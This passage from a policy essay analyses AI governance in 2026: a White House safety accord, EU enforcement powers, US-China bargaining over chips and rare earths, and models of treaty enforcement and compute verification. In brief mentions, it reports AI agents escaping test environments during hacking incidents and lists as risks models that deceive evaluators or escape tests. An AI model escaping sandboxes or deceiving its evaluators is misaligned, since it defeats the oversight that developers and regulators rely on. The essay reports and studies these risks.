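On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Amodei sat down with Trump to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

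- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord includes no penalties or new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

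A careless company could sign such an accord as easily as a careful one, so rivals learn very little from the signatures. They could learn more from the outside audits if companies published the results or shared them with one another. The accord might also make it easier for a company's safety staff to ask for money and authority, since their chief executive has publicly promised what they are asking for.

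None of the signatories faced a stated penalty for staying away. But a company that the same government had blacklisted in March and restricted again in June had obvious reasons to attend. Amodei had already been calling for outside evaluators, so his signature is weak evidence of pressure.

### The cryptography request

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Any further work would be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them.

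The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, though this does not show that they rejected one.

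The request concerned a small part of the companies' work and had a clear security purpose. If the weaknesses are serious, publishing them before anyone can repair the affected systems could expose banks, governments and ordinary users. The companies' response gives the NSA some of the protection it wanted and, as far as the public statement shows, leaves them free to continue the research.

The case for pausing research depends on whether others would soon find the same weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign developer is only months behind, a pause mainly delays the search for defences. That argument is weaker for the details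 of a working attack, because defenders can often fix the weakness without publishing them.

The NSA knew what to ask for only because the companies had reported what they found, and they might report less if it punished them. The agency probably understands this, but the companies also know what another part of the same department did to Anthropic, so it is hard for them to treat any request from the agency as entirely optional.

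### The EU's powers over model providers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger formal powers than the White House accord gives anyone. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026).

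A fine of that size would hurt, but threatening one is not coercion in the narrow sense. The act sets out providers' duties in advance and applies them to every company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear the provider's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before ordering a provider to change or withdraw a model, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make any commitments it offers legally binding. This lets the two sides bargain over how the provider will meet its existing duties.

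By early December, the Commission had not used these powers against the leading American developers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their hacking incidents as soon as that month. The agents involved had escaped from test environments, and some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

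If those lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over some of the most dangerous stages of development, which come before a company puts a model on the market. If they are wrong, a company that reports an accident may help the Commission build a case against it. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower fine.

Published rules still leave the European Commission some discretion. It decides whom to investigate and when, and it could be tempted to use a case as leverage in a trade dispute with Washington. A company can challenge the result in court, but it may lose European customers while it waits for a ruling.

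The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European defence ministry demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of a purely military model, the company could not rely on the act to defend its usage limits.

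## Rivalry and bargaining between states

No court can make the United States sell chips to China or China sell rare earths to the United States, although a US court can strike down an order against Anthropic. Each government protects itself mainly through what it can withhold in return. Both have used this power often since late 2024, and their AI safety talks take place within the trade negotiations that followed.

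### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that cutting trade ties often hurts one side far more than the other. Many theorists had expected trade to restrain states because cutting ties would hurt both sides. Global networks tend to develop a few hubs with many more connections than the rest, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on it.

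A state that controls a network's hub can monitor the information about other people's dealings that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, and Iran found it much harder to collect payment for its oil.

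A state needs legal authority over the hub and officials able to use that authority, but the hub can be abroad. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or equipment, so it can restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to China. In October 2025 China copied the method and claimed authority over some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Licensing also gives the state information, known as the panopticon effect, because applicants have to say who will use the goods and why.

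A chip keeps working for years after it is sold, so the seller loses most of the leverage that chip gave it. Gallium gives its seller more lasting leverage because factories use it up and have to keep buying it. The United States would keep more leverage by renting computing power to Chinese companies than by selling them chips, since it could end the rental at any time.

### Chips against rare earths

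The table draws on Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey*, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Expands limits on chip technology and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US |
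| February–April 2025 | Raises tariffs in steps to 145% | Raises tariffs to 125%; controls five metals, then seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies; announces a further 100% tariff and software controls | Widens its rare-earth controls |
| October–November 2025 | Shelves the subsidiary rule and trims tariffs | Suspends the wider controls and the 2024 ban for a year |
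| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese access to chips in third countries; plans a 20% tariff | Extends the suspensions into January 2027; threatens countermeasures |

The truce came from a meeting between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. It was due to end on 10 November 2026, but in September the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

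### Restraint or only a pause

The threats of autumn 2025 produced some restraint. Each side announced a measure that would have done serious harm, then shelved it within weeks. Nash's theory predicts something like this, since well-matched threats roughly cancel out.

But each side kept the means to repeat its threat. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had extended a suspension of restrictions aimed at the United States but had not dismantled its export controls. Companies still need licences, and a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the White House was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels". The May summit in Beijing had also produced no specific agreement on these minerals, according to fnnews (2026).

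The truce came under more strain in November 2026. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US went ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November, but China still extended its suspension of the minerals ban five days later.

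China may have judged the truce too valuable to break over a limited measure, as a forgiving player in a repeated game would. The United States also showed restraint, since Trump reportedly postponed tougher chip limits before the visit. But if China tolerates one small restriction to save the truce, the United States has less reason to avoid the next. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably treat it as a red line.

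A truce based on mutual dependence also weakens as each side becomes less dependent. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* describes research on the 2018–19 trade conflict that found American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. They have little reason to go back after paying to switch. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was building its own.

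Suppose the United States would gain 60 by permanently cutting China off from advanced chips, but would lose 10 a quarter from China's retaliation until other suppliers could replace China's rare earths. If replacing them would take three years, the United States would lose 120, so it keeps the truce. Once only five quarters remain, it would lose 50, so breaking the truce becomes worthwhile even though the United States still depends on China. China can foresee this, which gives it a reason to use its leverage earlier or to develop its own chip industry faster. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem.

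The truce therefore looks more like a pause than a settlement, and its short extensions suggest that both governments see it that way. It could end for political reasons sooner than for economic ones. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship from January, with China resorting to rare-earth restrictions.

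### What the summits produced on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led its first round in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. At the Washington summit, the two sides confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

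The White House announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a channel needs designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sun thinks it could work without strategic trust, because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents.

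The channel would be most useful if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other country and the victim had to decide whether it was under attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller would have to admit a failure and reveal something about its technology, and the other side might not believe the breach was an accident. Such channels have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

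Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, notes that the plan leaves out the private sector. This is a serious gap because a company will usually learn of an accident first. The White House accord that American developers signed days later did not require them to report to any public authority, so the US government might have nothing to pass on through the channel.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the round itself for the 27th. It is unclear from public reports whether the round took place.

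The leaders' own meeting on 19 November produced two understandings, neither detailed. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this. The phrase also leaves out smaller operations, where autonomous weapons are likely to appear first. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but clearer commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

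Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so he may have changed his mind. But the day before the announcement, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

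### The American case for staying ahead

Bessent argued in May that the United States could talk to China about AI "because we are in the lead". Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that Bessent doubted the talks would be the same if China were far ahead. In November, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

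A lead makes it less risky to begin talks, because the leader can share some safety methods and stay ahead. It also makes the leader less willing to give anything up, because an open race worries it less. If Washington regards its lead as a condition of cooperation, it can't offer China any agreement that would narrow the gap, and China has to accept second place in return for safety. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump gave China little reason to accept such terms when he said "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for superintelligence), as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

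American officials also say that China is catching up unfairly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a spring 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six. China called the accusation groundless.

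During talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an American official who sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

How much distillation contributes to China's progress matters for bargaining. If it explains most of that progress, American companies hold a second chokepoint in their models' outputs, and closing it would slow China down. American companies would mainly lose customers by closing it if distillation explains only a little. This chokepoint is also hard to control, because a company that sells answers to the public cannot easily stop customers from training their own models on them.

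Distillation also makes an American slowdown less attractive. A follower that can learn cheaply from the leader's released models will catch up faster if the leader pauses. This helps explain why Amodei combined his call for international coordination with demands to restrict distillation and chip sales.

### China's fear of containment

China's foreign ministry says it wants a fair system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, and continued dialogue with Washington. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026) quotes a spokesman who wants relations to rest on "respect, fairness and equal standing". English accounts usually give the last term as "reciprocity", which an American official may hear as a promise to return like for like, while a Chinese official means that neither side should treat the other as inferior. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*,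 found a similar gap between the two governments' accounts of the May summit, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

Beijing's main worry is that safety rules will become another way to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said so before the talks, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In July, Xi said that AI must stay under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

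American policy gives this worry some support. The Commerce Department issued the November rule on chips in third countries, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI dialogue. A Chinese official who discussed testing methods with the Treasury could reasonably wonder whether the answers would help shape the next export control.

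But suspicion of American motives does not show that the proposals are bad for China. One useful check is which side a rule would restrict first. A duty to stop when a model shows a dangerous capability would usually restrict the leading side first, so it would be a poor way to contain China. But a freeze at present levels of computing power would preserve the American lead indefinitely.

China appears to take some of the risks seriously. Concordia AI, a research group, found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says that a Chinese standards committee's latest framework lists as risks models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. But Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published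 any safety evaluation results with a release over the past year. The framework is only guidance, and Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing access to a developer during training. The United States does not legally require embedded evaluators either, so each side can cite the other's weak rules as a reason to keep its own.

### Keeping safety apart from trade, or linking them

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in The Korea Times, argues that governments should not trade tariff truces and chip access for promises about cross-border risks. She considers trust unrealistic, so she wants the talks to show each side what the other fears and is doing about it. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun similarly suggests discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings would also keep tariff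 threats off the agenda, which is the defence Schelling described.

China and the United States have so far handled AI within their trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the economic and trade consultations. This gives the dialogue two senior officials who meet often and can commit their governments, but it also means that trade disputes can disrupt work on AI safety. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing no longer knew whom in Washington to talk to.

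Linking issues allows trades that neither side would make on one issue alone. Suppose that if China opened its pre-release tests to American experts, China would lose 3 and gain 1, and the United States would gain 5. If the United States licensed more of its older chips to China, it would lose 2 and China would gain 4. If the two sides negotiate these separately, China refuses the first and the United States refuses the second. If they exchange one for the other, China gains 2 overall and the United States gains 3.

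An incident channel is different because each side benefits from it without further concessions. Suppose it is worth 1 to each side and costs almost nothing to run. If the two governments tie it to a trade truce with a one-in-three chance of collapse, they lose a third of its expected value, and the channel closes when relations are worst and a misunderstanding is most dangerous. In August 2022, for example, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

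It therefore seems best to keep trade disputes out of the arrangements both sides want anyway, such as the incident channel and the understanding on nuclear weapons. Linking issues makes more sense for demanding measures, such as outside access to tests or limits on training, which a country may accept only if it gets something in return. Thorbecke is right about the channel, but keeping issues strictly separate would probably leave China with no reason to accept anything more demanding.

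### Options for states without frontier developers

Most countries take no part in this bargaining, though the results affect them. They can align with a strong state, pool their resources, withhold supplies or access to their markets, or write rules that others may want to adopt.

Aligning with a strong state is the simplest option, and it gives that state benefits such as customers, diplomatic support and help in enforcing export controls. But once the strong state expects this support, it need not offer much in return. In the same week in November, Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand and his government made Thailand one of the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States were exempt. Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would take away a benefit that many countries hoped for.

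Farrell and Newman's account implies that controlling a chokepoint helps a small state only if a stronger state cannot claim authority over it. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, so the United States needs Dutch help to keep those machines out of China. But a US bill could force foreign companies, including ASML, to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. EU trade ministers discussed the bill in November, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. If the bill passed, the United States could impose by law the restrictions it now has to negotiate.

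Pooling would make smaller states harder to ignore, but a strong state can try to divide them. Suppose that a strong state would lose 6 by complying with a group's demand, that each member would gain 2, and that no member will act unless at least seven do. If exactly seven have joined, the strong state can offer one of them a little over 2 to leave, and the other six won't act. If ten have joined, it has to win over four and give up more than 8, so it loses less by complying. A coalition therefore needs more members than it takes to make the threat work. Europe's Anti-Coercion Instrument is open to the same tactic.

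There is some evidence that smaller states have similar priorities for AI. Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, analysed the national AI strategies that more than 70 countries have published since 2016. EU and Latin American countries form clusters with similar priorities, while China and the United States do not cluster with any other state. Singh takes this as a sign that something like global cooperation is already under way. Similar priorities would make a coalition easier to form, but a strategy document doesn't commit a government to giving up trade to support a neighbour.

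### Three proposals for the rest of the world

China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization appeals mainly to weaker states. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely base. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

Joining would be a form of alignment with China, though it would give those countries a formal say in the rules. China would gain users for its technology and support for its view of governance. Prospective members have some leverage before they join, because an organisation with few members is of little use to Beijing. They could ask for open-weight models and training in how to run them. In June the United States in effect switched off models that its allies were using, but no government can do that to a model a country has already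 downloaded. The country would still need chips and regular updates.

The organisation offers the United States much less. Joining would let Washington see Chinese standards as they were being written, but it would also strengthen a rival's institution.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, which Britain would pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whereas a group of Western allies would exclude China.

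Both powers could easily sign the part on human oversight, since Xi and Trump already say they want it. Disclosure would be a bigger concession. In return, a strong state would learn of accidents in other countries before the same failure reached its own systems. Britain can also offer expertise, because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but that work depends on access, which companies and their governments can withdraw. If Washington treats the compact as "globalist regulation", Britain has little leverage to change its mind. The compact may then be most useful to the other members, who could share incident reports among themselves.

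Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or find themselves "on the menu". On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

Such a coalition could offer American developers one large market with common rules and threaten to buy elsewhere. The threat is believable for ordinary uses, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models on average. It is much weaker for defence against cyberattacks, where the best closed models still have a large advantage. The coalition would also be easy to divide, since its members trade heavily with the United States, which can offer any of them lower tariffs in a separate deal.

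## Monitoring and enforcing agreements

Because no court can reliably enforce an agreement between the United States and China, each country relies on itself and other states to deter cheating. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

Enforcement of this kind needs four things:

- **A clear obligation.** Trump and Xi agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, but nobody has defined "major".
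- **Detection.** Other parties must be able to find out about a violation.
- **Attribution.** They must also know who is responsible, which is hard if a government can blame a company or an AI agent acting on its own.
- **A response.** Somebody must impose a cost larger than the violator's gain.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a party gains by cheating, L what it loses if others respond, and q the probability that they detect the violation, attribute it correctly and respond. The party has no reason to cheat if

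q × L > G.

A violation draws a response with probability q, which falls with each step needed to respond. If the other parties have an 80% chance of detecting the violation, a 90% chance of then attributing it correctly and a 50% chance of then daring to respond, q is 36%.

Suppose a strong state and a weak one agree to limit the size of their AI training runs. Either would gain 12 by secretly exceeding the limit, and each has a 60% chance of being caught if it does. If the weak state is caught, the strong one cuts off its chip supply, and the weak state loses 50. Its expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain, so it complies. If the strong state is caught, the weak one stops exporting minerals to it, and the strong state loses only 15. Its expected loss of 9 is less than the gain, so it cheats, even though both states face the same rules and inspectors.

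The agreement would hold if q for the strong state rose above 80%, or if other states joined the response and raised the penalty above 20. If the penalty were only 10, even certain detection would not be enough. Deterring a strong state therefore requires closer inspection than deterring a weak one, but real agreements often inspect strong states less closely.

Inspectors can also accuse a party that has done nothing wrong. If this happens with probability e, the condition becomes (q − e) × L > G, because a party that complies can still be punished. With e at 10%, the weak state would still comply, but it would lose 5 on average despite keeping every promise. Larger penalties deter more cheating but also make honest states more reluctant to join, while more accurate inspections reduce both the cheating and the reluctance.

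### A long future helps enforcement but delays agreement

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled these as two linked stages. In the enforcement stage, a state that complies receives z a year. A state that cheats receives a larger amount, a, until the other side notices after a delay of Δ years. Cooperation then ends for good, and the cheater loses c a year. Complying is at least as good if

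r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)],

where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, a state gets a = 1.5 a year while it cheats undetected, and both states discount the future at a yearly rate of r = 0.5. If cooperation ended, the strong state would lose 0.1 a year and the weak state 1. Under an equal split, the strong state complies only if the other side would catch it cheating within about 11 months, while the weak state complies even if detection would take about 22. If the strong state gets 0.7 instead, the limits become about 17 and 18 months. The unequal deal can therefore survive slower detection, and Fearon concludes that sometimes only deals favouring the more powerful side are enforceable.

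Enforcement is easier when the future is long, meaning r is small. If r rose to 2 because one side might soon win the AI race, each limit would shrink to a quarter of its length. Under an equal split, the other side would then have to catch the strong state within three months, which is less time than some training runs take.

A long future has the opposite effect on bargaining. Suppose only two deals are possible, and each state holds out for the one it prefers. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay in years is

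(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are what the first state would get under its preferred deal and under the other one, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' annual costs without an agreement. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.3, and the costs are again 0.1 and 1, the expected delay is under six months when r is 0.5 and more than two years when r is 0.1. Patient states hold out longer because the better deal would benefit them for many years and waiting costs them little.

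This result depends partly on there being only two possible deals. Fearon notes that in such models, states typically agree at once if they can propose any compromise and each knows how much delay would harm the other. If they are unsure of this, delay can return, because a state can show that it is able to withstand delay by holding out.

Fearon also argues that states will not bargain seriously over an agreement they don't expect to be able to enforce. They may talk about how to monitor one, or sign something vague for political reasons. The summits' thin results on AI fit this pattern. A temporary agreement should be easier to reach because its terms matter for less time. A two-year trial of pacing might therefore be more realistic than a permanent limit, but each side would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

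### What high compliance proves

States appear to keep most of their treaties, even though other states seldom punish violations. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether this means enforcement is unimportant.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that no one can measure the general level of compliance. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They propose assuming that states tend to comply, because this assumption is more useful for designing treaties. Governments rarely have time to recalculate the benefits of every promise, and their officials follow established rules by routine. States also need not sign treaties that conflict with their interests.

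Chayes and Chayes argue that most violations happen because the wording is ambiguous, a government lacks the capacity to comply, or circumstances change, rather than because a government deliberately breaks the agreement. They consider military and economic sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves little about cooperation. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. States similarly choose treaties they can keep, many of which require little more than they would have done anyway. SALT II, for example, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their total nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

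Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the amount of change it requires. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets deeper.

States have also violated agreements deliberately. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships, and Japan broke it systematically and often secretly. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. The United States also built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit.

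The deep nuclear cuts at the end of the Cold War are the strongest evidence against Downs and colleagues, because the treaties requiring them had no formal penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that the cuts may have owed little to the treaties. Each side could also respond to violations by withdrawing, as the United States did in 2019 when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations.

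For AI, each view seems right about a different sort of promise. A country that fails to report an accident because it has no agency to investigate one needs help more than punishment. But a binding limit on training would require the leading states to give up a great deal, so they would be strongly tempted to cheat. Good compliance with the White House accord, which has no penalties, would be weak evidence that such a limit could last.

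### Unequal rules in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

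The other members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with cameras, radiation sensors and over 23,000 seals. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the regime combines routine inspections with special ones. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

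The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate towards disarmament has no deadline, no inspectors and no penalty. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto any measure against itself. The chance that a violation is detected (q) and the loss to the violator (L) are therefore high for weak states and close to zero for strong ones.

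The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea apparently valued the bomb more than what it lost through them. Most analysts think there would be more nuclear states without the treaty. But many members might never have wanted a bomb, so the number of states that comply overstates what the inspections achieve.

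Most non-nuclear states probably stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they benefit from one another's restraint. A country is safer if its neighbours are not building bombs. An unequal AI agreement could last for the same reason, even if weaker members resented the stronger members' privileges.

Some enforcement has taken place outside the NPT's procedures. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, an NPT member, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had never signed the treaty, and the United States was allowed under it to keep its own nuclear weapons.

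### Antigua's right to retaliate

In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American bans on online gambling broke a US promise to open its market to foreign services. The WTO's appeal judges largely agreed in 2005. They accepted that the United States could restrict online betting to protect public morals, but found it had not shown that it applied the same restrictions to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. In 2007 another panel found that the United States had still not complied with the ruling.

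When a country fails to comply with a WTO ruling, the usual response is to raise tariffs on its goods. But Antigua bought about half its imports from the United States, while its purchases made up less than 0.02% of American exports. Tariffs would have raised prices for Antiguans and barely affected American exporters. WTO arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend protection for American intellectual property, which could include films, music and software, up to a value of $21 million a year, though Antigua had asked for $3.4 billion.

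Antigua received final authorisation in January 2013 but did not use it in the years that followed. American officials had called the idea government-authorised piracy and warned that it would drive away foreign investors. The United States had also begun withdrawing its original promise on gambling and had offered the European Union, Japan and Canada concessions in other industries as compensation.

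Antigua could point to a clear obligation, and it could easily detect the violation because American gambling laws are public. Enforcement failed because the penalty was trivial for the United States and Antigua could not impose it without risking greater harm to itself.

Downs and colleagues welcomed the WTO's system because retaliation no longer required the violator's consent. Antigua's case shows that permission to retaliate is not enough. WTO retaliation is also limited to the harm the victim suffered, but deterrence requires a penalty larger than the violator's gain. This limit makes the penalty too low when a violation benefits a powerful state a lot and hurts a small one slightly.

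A small state that lost access to AI models promised under a treaty would face the same problem. It could do better if the treaty let all members retaliate together, though each would be tempted to leave retaliating to the others.

### How to check what AI developers are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declarations about its AI computing are true, and that it has no large undeclared projects.

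| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspections | Missing chips; hidden data centres | The location of computing power, including military sites | Largely, for big sites |
| Sensors and network taps | Forbidden training in a known data centre | Possibly models, data and code | No |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has run | The same, with a risk of hidden backdoors | Only in part |
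| Embedded evaluators | Broken internal rules; misleading safety reports | Trade secrets and unreleased capabilities | Yes within a country; untested between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the people involved know | The informants; possibly unrelated secrets | Yes, but their reliability is unknown |

A chip register lists the type, location and serial number of every advanced chip, and inspectors compare it with factory and sales records. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips. TSMC alone produces about 90% of the most advanced processors. China's growing domestic production makes the records less complete.

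Chips that a state has left off the register are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence agencies can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

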